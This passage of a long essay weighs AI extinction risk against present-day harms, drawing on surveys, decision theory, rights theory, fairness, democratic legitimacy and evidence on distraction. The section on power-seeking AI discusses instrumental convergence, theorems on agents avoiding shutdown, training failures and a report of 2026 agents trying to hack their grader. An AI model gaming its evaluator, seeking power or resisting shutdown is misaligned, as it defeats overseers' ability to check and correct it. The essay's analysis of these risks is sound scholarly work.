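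Small changes in wording also change the answers. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, Grace and colleagues asked different people different versions of the question. Three versions produced a median of 5%. The fourth asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment through humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The narrower question should not have a higher answer, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes. The respondents were probably not reporting a number they already had in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the framing may have biased the survey toward alarm. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the method have led people to underrate how robust it is.

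The results depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk nearly the same question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered the original version in 2023, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not typical.

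The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set a deadline and a stricter outcome for its forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months they made forecasts, argued in teams and earned money for persuasive reasoning. The organizers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause this by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, a gap that the months of debate had hardly narrowed.

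The superforecasters have shown their skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, but they have done badly on AI. They expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. The superforecasters' ten-year error makes their estimate of 0.38% a poor one to rely on without further argument, though they could have underestimated how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

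One survey seems to contradict all this. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and they analyzed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). The central, open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* notes that Nature covered the result in April 2026, and concludes that public debate about AI is badly miscalibrated.

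That headline is wrong. The 3.4% counts only the people whose greatest worry is existential risk. O’Donovan and colleagues counted related answers separately, with 4.0% for alignment and control and 1.0% for human disempowerment. An answer could fall under as many as three headings, so the three together cover at most 8.4% of answers, about the same share as misinformation. The coding recorded the type of worry and not its scale, so some of the malicious uses people had in mind could be catastrophic too.

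All three results can be true together. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually disempower humanity may well name misinformation as their greatest worry, because they are almost certain that AI will fill the internet with it. The surveys also sampled different groups. Grace and colleagues asked people who publish at top venues, while O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed anyone who had posted a paper in the field, including scientists who merely use AI tools and social scientists who study its effects. In both surveys, the people who responded may also have been unrepresentative. Only about one in twenty of the people O'Donovan and colleagues emailed completed the questionnaire.

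The comparison is still awkward for people who put extinction first. If the two groups hold even roughly similar views, at most about one in six of those who put the risk at 10% or more also name this danger as their main worry. Either most researchers do not rank their worries by expected harm, or they do not take their own percentages very seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues prefer to avoid such percentages because they think these hide the diversity and uncertainty in the field. They found that 5% of researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. Much of the disagreement about danger therefore probably comes from disagreement about what people will be able to build.

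Researchers' views may have changed since 2024. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But someone could favor that policy because they worry about jobs or concentrated power rather than extinction.

### Rough guesses and tiny chances

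Loi and colleagues' complaint about false precision applies to all of these probabilities, since they are guesses. The usual reply is that a low probability is also a guess. Someone who opposes a $1 billion program because the risk is unknowable is acting as if they knew the program would not lower the risk by even one in 4.4 million, and knowing that would require strong evidence.

This reply is correct but leaves out a subtler problem. Suppose an official has to choose among a hundred proposals and can only guess how much good each would do. The official has probably overestimated the proposal that looks best, and the rougher the guesses, the larger the likely error. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It is worst when some estimates are solid, such as lives saved by vaccines, and others could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The remedy is to lower the rough estimates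 before comparing them. How much to lower them is another judgment, but if the original estimates put a program against extinction only slightly ahead of a vaccine, the official should probably choose the vaccine.

A related objection is that large stakes can make absurdly small chances look important. If a stranger promised to save a trillion trillion lives in return for five dollars, the expected value might look very high even if the chance that the promise was true were one in a billion billion, yet nobody should pay. Defenders of the extinction argument answer that a risk of 1%, or even 0.38%, is not absurdly small, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely.

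But that is the size of the whole risk, and no single grant or regulation removes all of it. A typical research project might lower the risk by one in a billion, if it does anything. Much ordinary safety work is like this. One dam inspection almost never prevents a flood, but a sensible country inspects its dams anyway. The important question is how large the stakes must be before the project looks worthwhile. If we count only people alive today, a one-in-a-billion reduction saves about eight lives in expectation, and a funder can weigh that against the project's price in the normal way. If we count 100 trillion future people, it saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and almost any project with a story about the far future will look worthwhile. So the objection is serious against the longtermist version of the argument but weak against the version that counts only the living.

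### Would an AI seek power?

Other critics doubt the reasons behind the probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument about loss of control into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held. By 2070:

- it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents (65%);
- people will have strong incentives to build them (80%);
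- aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use (40%);
- some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways (65%);
- this will grow until humanity has lost all its power (40%);
- that loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on the middle steps. They depend on instrumental convergence, the claim, also made by Häggström, that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but points out that an agent will not necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower everyone. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because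 he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument works only if AIs care so little about such things that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

An AI can be misaligned without being dangerous. For example, one that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be harmless. Researchers have seen training go wrong in practice. One agent was supposed to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another system was rewarded for the height of a red block's top edge, so it stood the block on its end instead of stacking it on a blue one. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems with no understanding of what people wanted. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, whether it would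 do that, it refused for the right reasons.

That test is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right behavior without being disposed to follow it. In 2026, OpenAI agents far more capable than GPT-4o tried to hack the program grading them, though they could presumably have explained why cheating was wrong. But cheating on a test is closer to petty dishonesty than to seizing control of the world, and Thorstad asks why one should lead to the other.

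Some researchers have tried to answer with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about agents that always choose the best route to their goals. In a simple case, an agent can turn left, where it is switched off, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. If the four outcomes have different values, and those values are shuffled in every possible way, the best outcome is on the right in three quarters of the shuffles. The agent therefore avoids being switched off for most of the goals it could have. Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind do not establish the catastrophic claim either. The example helps show why, since developers do not pick an AI's goals by shuffling, and an agent can prefer to keep its own options open without deciding to take away everyone else's.

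Thorstad shows that the leading arguments leave a gap, but he does not show that AIs will not seek power. A reader he convinces might lower the probability of Carlsmith's fourth step from 65% to 5%. The total would then fall to about 0.4%, which is close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction. A risk of that size would still justify a good deal of spending if the spending reduced it. His argument also does not apply to misuse, because there the AI only has to follow instructions.

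### Whether anything works

The fourth premise has the least evidence. Surveys collect estimates of how likely extinction is, but the formula requires an estimate of how much a particular measure would reduce that likelihood. Nobody has measured such a reduction, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since humanity gets only one attempt.

The $4.4 trillion figure is based on cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage point. That would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, which sounds modest, but more than a quarter of the 0.38% risk the superforecasters estimate, which would be a remarkable achievement for any policy. People who disagree about the probability should therefore also disagree about the benefit, unless they think small risks are proportionally easier to reduce.

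Some measures meant to reduce extinction risk might increase it. Christiano and other researchers developed training from human feedback partly as safety work. It made models more obedient, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell, which brought in money and competitors. People who worry about extinction still disagree about whether it made humanity safer. A strict rule in one country could likewise let a more careless developer elsewhere take the lead.

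Defenders can reply that uncertainty about what works is a reason to do research. Studying whether evaluators can detect dangerous behavior is cheap compared with $4.4 trillion, and it produces knowledge even if the first methods fail. This is a good argument for a substantial research budget, but a much weaker one for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse. It also does not show that the next dollar would achieve more if spent on extinction risk than on a harm people already know how to prevent.

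### Gambling with humanity

The arguments so far assume that anyone who cares about total welfare will want to avoid extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that this may be false. His center published the 2023 extinction statement, so he takes the danger seriously. He worries that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to bring it about.

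Suppose a company could launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of creating a million times as much happiness as the world contains now. The expected gain is 900,000 times today's happiness. The expected loss is a tenth of today's happiness, plus a tenth of whatever happiness humanity would otherwise have had in the future. Someone who only maximizes expected welfare would launch, unless waiting would offer the same gain at better odds.

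Longtermists tend to favor delaying AI, but someone at an AI company may reject delay because they believe that a rival will launch first or that a pause would become permanent. And if happy AIs count for as much as happy people, a future in which they replace humanity is not a loss. The argument's first premise, that extinction is the largest loss, then fails under the theory that many people use to support it.

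*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a post on an effective altruist forum, praises Hendrycks's article and urges the movement to prepare an answer. One possible answer is that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a moral principle. Slave owners would have disliked what impartial concern for everyone's welfare implied about slavery, but the principle was right. This defends impartiality in general, but it doesn't make it any safer to let a few impartial people at a company act on their own estimate of the odds.

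Counting only people now alive removes the replacement problem, since happy AIs wouldn't compensate those people for dying, but it can still favor risking extinction for the sake of growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones models an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, people who care only about their own lives would do best to run the AI for about forty years. Over that time they would face about a one-in-three chance of extinction, and if they survived they would be about 55 times richer. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the total risk worth taking drops to a few percent, though it rises again if AI also lets people live much longer.

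So the calculation can justify either extreme caution or accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction, depending on how much good a person expects from AI and how much they value it. Anyone who thinks no company may take such a risk on everyone's behalf, however good the odds, needs a principle about rights, because expected harm alone cannot justify that view.

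## Objections from rights, fairness and democratic authority

Some philosophers reject adding up gains and losses across different people, a method that can justify either caution or a gamble. One person can sensibly accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers and benefits. When one person suffers so that another can benefit, a larger total doesn't help the one who suffers. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians ignore this difference and reason about a society as if it were one person. Someone who agrees with Rawls can accept every probability in the case for putting extinction first and still deny that the total determines what anyone should do.

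### Rights and disasters

Judging actions only by the expected number of lives saved can justify terrible acts. If 100 trillion people might live in the future, killing a billion people now would be justified as long as it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Counting only people now alive raises that threshold to 12 percentage points, but the killing could still be justified.

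Robert Nozick explained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how rights could rule this out. He called them "side constraints", meaning limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Suppose a mob will kill several people unless a sheriff punishes somebody for a crime, and the sheriff can frame an innocent man. If the sheriff's goal were to minimize violations of rights, he should frame him. Nozick thought he may not, because the innocent man's right limits what the sheriff may do to him, even if the mob will then kill several people.

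Nozick was a libertarian, but African ethics can lead to a similar view from a very different starting point. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) describes a strand of it in which belonging to a community gives each person a superlative value. On that view too, it may be wrong to impose a sacrifice on one person to help many.

Side constraints forbid certain actions rather than rank problems. Paying researchers to test AI models violates nobody's rights on most accounts, so someone who accepts side constraints could spend the whole AI safety budget on preventing extinction. But the state itself often causes present-day harms. When police jail a man because of a false match, they violate his rights and must stop doing so, whatever else the government is working on. Stopping usually takes few resources. In Osorio's case, the detective needed only to find out whether Osorio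 had been at the bank. Much of what rights require here therefore takes very little away from work on extinction.

The harder cases are those in which preventing extinction would violate someone's rights. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints hold even against "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers who believe in rights think that rights give way when the stakes are high enough. On these threshold views, a state may not imprison a hundred innocent programmers to save a hundred and one lives, but perhaps it may do so to save a million. Critics ask why the threshold should be a million and not 999,999. The question is fair, but many useful distinctions lack exact boundaries, and the death of 8.2 billion people would exceed any threshold these philosophers would set.

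But extinction is only a possibility, and philosophers disagree about how a threshold applies to possibilities. If a million lives *in expectation* are enough, the state may imprison the programmers once doing so cuts the chance of extinction by about one in 8,200. This brings back the multiplication of lives by probabilities that rights were supposed to limit. If the disaster has to be practically certain, even Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent would not be enough. Neither would the epidemic risk that justifies quarantine, in which states confine many people who turn out to be healthy. Quarantine suggests an intermediate standard, under which heavier and longer burdens on innocent people require better evidence.

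Threshold views also face a puzzle about adding up small steps, which Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in a general form in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Suppose a thousand measures each violate somebody's rights and each cut the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. Each would save 82,000 lives in expectation, far short of a threshold of a million. Together they would cut the chance by one percentage point and save 82 million lives in expectation. The state may adopt none of the measures if it judges them separately, but all of them if it judges them as a package. Threshold theorists have no agreed answer, and the puzzle matters in practice because legislatures pass measures in packages.

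Whether a small probability of extinction reaches the threshold again depends on how much a measure would lower that probability, and nobody has measured this. A threshold theorist should conclude that the risk of extinction could in principle justify violating rights, but that on present evidence it almost never does.

The best reply to the argument from rights is that building dangerous AI may violate rights too. Nozick asked how small a chance of harming people must be before imposing it stops being a violation. It cannot have to be zero, or nobody could drive a car. He considered allowing some risky acts if whoever takes the risk compensates the victims, which no company could do after extinction. If a laboratory exposes everyone on Earth to a 1% chance of death without asking them, stopping it is closer to self-defense than to sacrificing the innocent, and needs no threshold to justify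 it. Jones's calculation lacks the principle that a company may not run a one-in-three chance of killing people who have not agreed to it, however rich the survivors would be.

Rights limit the means that anyone may use, including people trying to prevent human extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the campaign group PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" after an attack linked to someone who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the group's public Discord server. A utilitarian would probably condemn the attack too, because violence discredits a movement, but that reason would no longer apply if violence worked.

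### Who bears the harm

Jecker and colleagues, who are bioethicists, raise a different objection, arguing that today's harms fall heavily on people who already have less. They cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. They also point to the people missing from the data developers use to build AI. In 2018 the World Economic Forum reported that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds. In Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, the average household generated none.

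Kamala Harris (2023), then US vice president, made the point more personal in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech she gave at the American embassy in London on November 1, 2023, the day before she joined Britain's AI safety summit. She accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father whom biased facial recognition sends to prison. She concluded that AI safety has to deal with the "full spectrum" of risk.

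As a definition, this is a play on words. A term that covers both human extinction and one person's loss of health coverage doesn't help us compare them. But Harris also raised a serious question about how large a loss is to the person who suffers it. A man who dies because his insurer refuses treatment loses his whole future, and his death would be no worse for him if a billion strangers died too.

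In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek considered a case where one stranger needs a whole dose of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. He would toss a coin to decide between saving the one and saving the five, because nobody suffers five deaths. Few philosophers go that far. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed a milder approach, which compares people's objections to a policy one person at a time, without adding them together.

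Scanlon's method can change which project comes first. Suppose a sum of money could fund either research that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion or lawyers who would save five patients from fatal refusals of care. Adding up lives favors the research, which would save about eight people in expectation. Scanlon's method compares people's claims one at a time. Each patient's life is at stake, while the research lowers each person's risk of death by only one in a billion, so the patients have much stronger claims. Their claims would still be stronger if the research were a thousand times as effective. This is a better argument for prioritizing present-day harms than Harris's wordplay, and it is strongest against small projects whose value comes entirely from multiplying a tiny chance by billions of people.

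Always putting identifiable victims first has a well-known weakness, though. A country that did so would spend any amount to rescue trapped miners and nothing to make mines safer, and more miners would die. Comparing people one at a time also favors preventing extinction once the stakes for each person are large. A measure that cut the risk by one percentage point would spare everyone a one-in-a-hundred chance of death, which is more than most safety laws do for anyone.

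The obvious reply to the argument from fairness is that extinction would kill disadvantaged people too. By a rough calculation, a program against extinction has to cut the risk by about one in 35,000 to save as many lives as the best health charities could with $1 billion. Suppose each death among the poorest tenth of humanity counts as ten, and everyone the charities save belongs to that group. If the extra weight applied only to the people the charities save, the program would have to cut the risk by one in 3,500. But extinction would also kill all 820 million people in the poorest tenth, and giving their deaths the same weight lowers the required cut to about one in 7,000. Special concern for the poor therefore makes the required cut five times larger, which is a substantial difference but doesn't rule out such a program.

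Equality alone cannot settle the matter either. If everyone died, nobody would be worse off than anybody else, so a person who cared only about gaps between people would have no objection. Anyone who finds that absurd already believes that some harms are terrible even when they fall on everyone equally.

The risk of extinction is itself unfairly distributed, if we look at who gains from taking it. AI companies' owners and customers have received most of the benefits so far. A family in Mozambique without internet access receives very few, had no say in the decision to take the risk, and would die with everyone else. Jecker and colleagues note that non-Western traditions may also support concern for the future, since some African philosophers think of past, present and future generations as one community. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) also bring future generations into the discussion of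 fairness in their response, *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, whose subtitle calls for "multigenerational bioethics".

Jecker and colleagues want people to take extinction seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns", without assuming that longtermism is the best response. The argument from fairness can support little more than this. The man in Harris's example has a claim to some of society's effort, and the government cannot answer him just by pointing to a larger number. But his claim does not settle how large a share he and others like him should get.

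### Who may set the priority

Many of the people who argue for putting extinction first belong to a small and unusual group. Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this complaint from the inside in *Democratising Risk*. When they posted the first version in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

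They argue that the most influential approach in their field combines strong longtermism with the beliefs that technologically enhanced successors could live far better lives than ours and that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. Few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some consequentialists want to maximize total well-being.

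These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under Bostrom's early definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. The definition puts that future in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next week. Most people would surely object, and they would be right to ask who chose the definition.

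The example is much less damaging to the narrower claim about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and they recommend studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable.

Their remedy is to let citizens deliberate and vote on which risks to take, partly because they think the people who would bear a risk should choose whether to run it. They also think that diverse groups make better decisions, citing work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page in which mixed teams of problem solvers beat teams of individually stronger but similar ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems when applied to AI risks, because Hong and Page's problem solvers all agreed on what a good solution was, and people who rank AI risks often do not.

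The last reason is that voters restrain extreme policies, because they are unlikely to accept one that might kill many of them. Cremer and Kemp have in mind measures such as sacrificing a billion living people for slightly better odds of a galactic utopia. They also observe that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments, and that experts complain about the public's fear of nuclear power and genetically modified food. The same caution could lead voters to give extinction risk from AI a higher priority.

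Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson applied the demand for wider participation to AI in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science* in July 2023. Nelson had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Lazar and Nelson argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists, should decide alone which risks count and which values a "safe" AI should serve. According to Stanford University's account of a workshop that Lazar helped organize, much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a good deal about the harms. The participants were unsure exactly what role such groups should have.

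Some people object to broadening the idea of AI safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund, who called grouping the survival of civilization with the diversity of computer-generated pictures a "purposeful confusion of terms". Solana is right that these are different problems, but one can name them separately and still want more than a few technologists to decide how much each matters.

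In September 2026, Amodei's call for a slowdown revived the argument in a more practical form. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, replied within a week in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf mainly objects to the plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the government that sends them can impose heavy fines.

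Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators would hardly be independent if the company's own backers paid them that much, and that if they earned a fifth of it, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he proposed making companies liable when their products hack websites, with penalties severe enough that companies would slow down to avoid them.

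Karpf therefore also wants frontier AI development to slow down. He disagrees with Amodei about who should enforce the slowdown, and he never argues that extinction should rank below other harms. People who distrust regulation can use the same conflict of interest to argue against new rules. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls for "broad-based deliberation" and treats Amodei's financial stake as a reason to be wary when he asks for aggressive regulation.

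Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate. In November, Amodei (2026) partly met Karpf's objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the pace of frontier AI and how far AI systems may improve themselves. Unlike a promise, a law can compel a company to comply. Karpf could still say that Anthropic, which has begun to follow the framework voluntarily, would gain if its rivals had to follow it too. That is a good reason for legislators to hear from other people before they copy Amodei's list, but it does not show that the items on the list are wrong.

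### What voters say

The most direct reply to the objection from democratic authority is that elected governments can choose to put preventing extinction first. If a parliament did so after an open debate, nobody could fairly say that a handful of technologists had imposed that ranking. The parliament could also decide to put liberty, fairness and democracy first.

American polls from the autumn of 2026 found widespread fear of extinction, though the answers depend on what pollsters asked. Some pollsters asked whether the danger exists. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. The word "terrified" comes from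 the headline, and people can believe AI could destroy humanity without being terrified of it.

Other pollsters asked how concerned people are. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause "the end of humanity" rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. A government's mandate to act on extinction risk may therefore depend on whether liberals or conservatives elected it.

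None of these figures shows that the public puts extinction *first*, since a person can worry about human survival and worry more about keeping a job. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the university's poll that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans. This does not clearly favor present-day harms, because using AI to harm others could mean anything from faking a photograph to causing a pandemic. In a Chapman University survey about many kinds of fears, Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it, and that they worried about jobs.

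The public seems to want protection from both kinds of harm, and the polls give neither side a mandate to drop the other's concerns. The clearest majority was for a procedural measure, with 86% in the Quinnipiac poll supporting independent safety standards for AI companies. Fewer were concerned about human survival.

Polls are also a poor substitute for the deliberation that Cremer and Kemp have in mind, in which people hear the evidence and argue before they vote. Americans are about 4% of the people extinction would kill, and attitudes to AI differ between countries. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries in which nervousness about AI was highest in mostly English-speaking countries and lowest in Japan, South Korea and Eastern Europe. A vote in Congress would give American policy a democratic basis, but Congress could not consent to the risk for people in other countries.

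No institution can hold that worldwide vote, and there may not be time to create one if the shorter forecasts are right. In the meantime, a company that carries on at full speed is also choosing which risks other people will run, with even less authority than Congress has. The demand for democratic authority therefore counts as much against racing ahead as against a slowdown designed by the companies themselves.

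## Whether attention to extinction crowds out other harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction draws attention, time and money away from present-day harms. Voters can want protection from every kind of harm at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. Evidence could show whether talk of extinction has this effect, but when the argument became popular in 2023, people on both sides mostly asserted their answer without citing any.

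### How a distraction would work

A Nature editorial in June 2023 compared talk of an AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. The editors gave reasons to expect such a distraction but did not measure whether it was happening.

A month later, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at least described how attention to extinction could crowd out other harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many problems. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole profession can focus on the same problem. Rules designed for one danger may also interfere with addressing another. For example, restricting the open release of AI models to prevent a runaway AI may make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small firms to compete.

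Richards and colleagues think that giving priority to extinction may hinder work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true". Their reason is that solving present problems, such as online manipulation, would also make a disaster less likely. That is plausible for manipulation, but auditing hiring software would do little to stop an AI from escaping human control, and time spent on the audit is time not spent on runaway AI. Work on extinction can also help with present harms. People worried about extinction often want outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, which could help to expose a biased model.

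Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction argument into explicit premises. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- technology executives dominate the debate about policy and argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks;
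- politicians concentrate their bills on AI that does not exist yet.

If talk of extinction has these effects, the argument continues, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw anything away from addressing present-day harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the fear, and some of the money could pay for work on present-day harms. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. As for how companies frame the risks, Google took its Gemini image generator offline in February 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, so it was not ignoring present-day problems. That year, California's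 governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues show that the distraction argument lacks evidence, but not that it is false. Their counterexamples are anecdotes, and one governor's decisions cannot represent every politician's. They also ask whether talk of extinction made executives powerful, but a critic could say that it gave already powerful people a convenient subject. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Swoboda and colleagues do concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend money cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

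The argument also groups together public concern, news coverage, money and staff, and legislative time, though attention to extinction may affect each differently. A voter can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but a committee that spends an afternoon on frontier AI has less time for hiring software.

### Public concern

Public concern is the only one of the four that researchers have tested with experiments. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of each article, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers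 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing would be similar across subjects. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If concern about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of those harms. The table gives the changes in those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

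| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 3,000 Americans | Is AI capable of causing them? (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | How large would the impact be? (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3: 4,800 Americans | Is AI capable of causing them? (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
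| 3 | Is AI capable of causing them? (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | How large would the impact be? (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other is a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop was probably due to chance, since Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. But all the participants in the third experiment were American, so that experiment could not have detected an effect that exists only in Britain.

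These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. Rating scales also let people avoid choosing between the two kinds of harm, because someone can give both a nine. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

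In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who believe that the danger of extinction is real, looked at which messages about AI would move the public to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times. Jobs ranked first and extinction last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, who liked the extinction messages better than most groups did, extinction ranked only fourth.

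Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction persuades few people, so it is unlikely to dominate public concern. But they did not test whether it crowds out other harms. Extinction could still fill newspapers and committee hearings while prompting hardly anyone to write to their representative, which would be bad for both camps. They also ran the test almost a year before the alarm of September 2026, and people might answer differently now.

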